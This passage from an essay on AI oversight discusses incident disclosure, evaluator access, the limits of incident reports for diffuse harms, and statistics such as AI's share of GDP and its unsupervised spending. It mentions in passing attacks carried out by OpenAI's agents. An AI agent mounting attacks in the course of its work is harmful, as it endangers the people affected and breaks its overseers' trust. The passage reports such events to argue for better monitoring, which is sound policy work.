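Amodei also wants companies to publicly disclose serious incidents that they attribute to a new model. The evaluators inside the companies would report incidents too, and he welcomes a hotline for the United States and China to report them to each other. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the evaluators but writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks a company could easily game its own risk assessments.

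Incident reports suit failures that happen on a particular day and have an identifiable cause, such as the attacks by OpenAI's agents or the loss of Air France Flight 447. Most of the harms in the twelve cases did not fit this description. Each thyroid operation in Korea removed a real cancer, and hospitals could defend each bill by pointing to the patient's record. No clinic had an incident to report, and researchers saw the harm only when they calculated the totals.

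Detecting such effects requires regular statistics. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These measures would be most useful if governments began collecting them now, because later studies will need figures from before the change.
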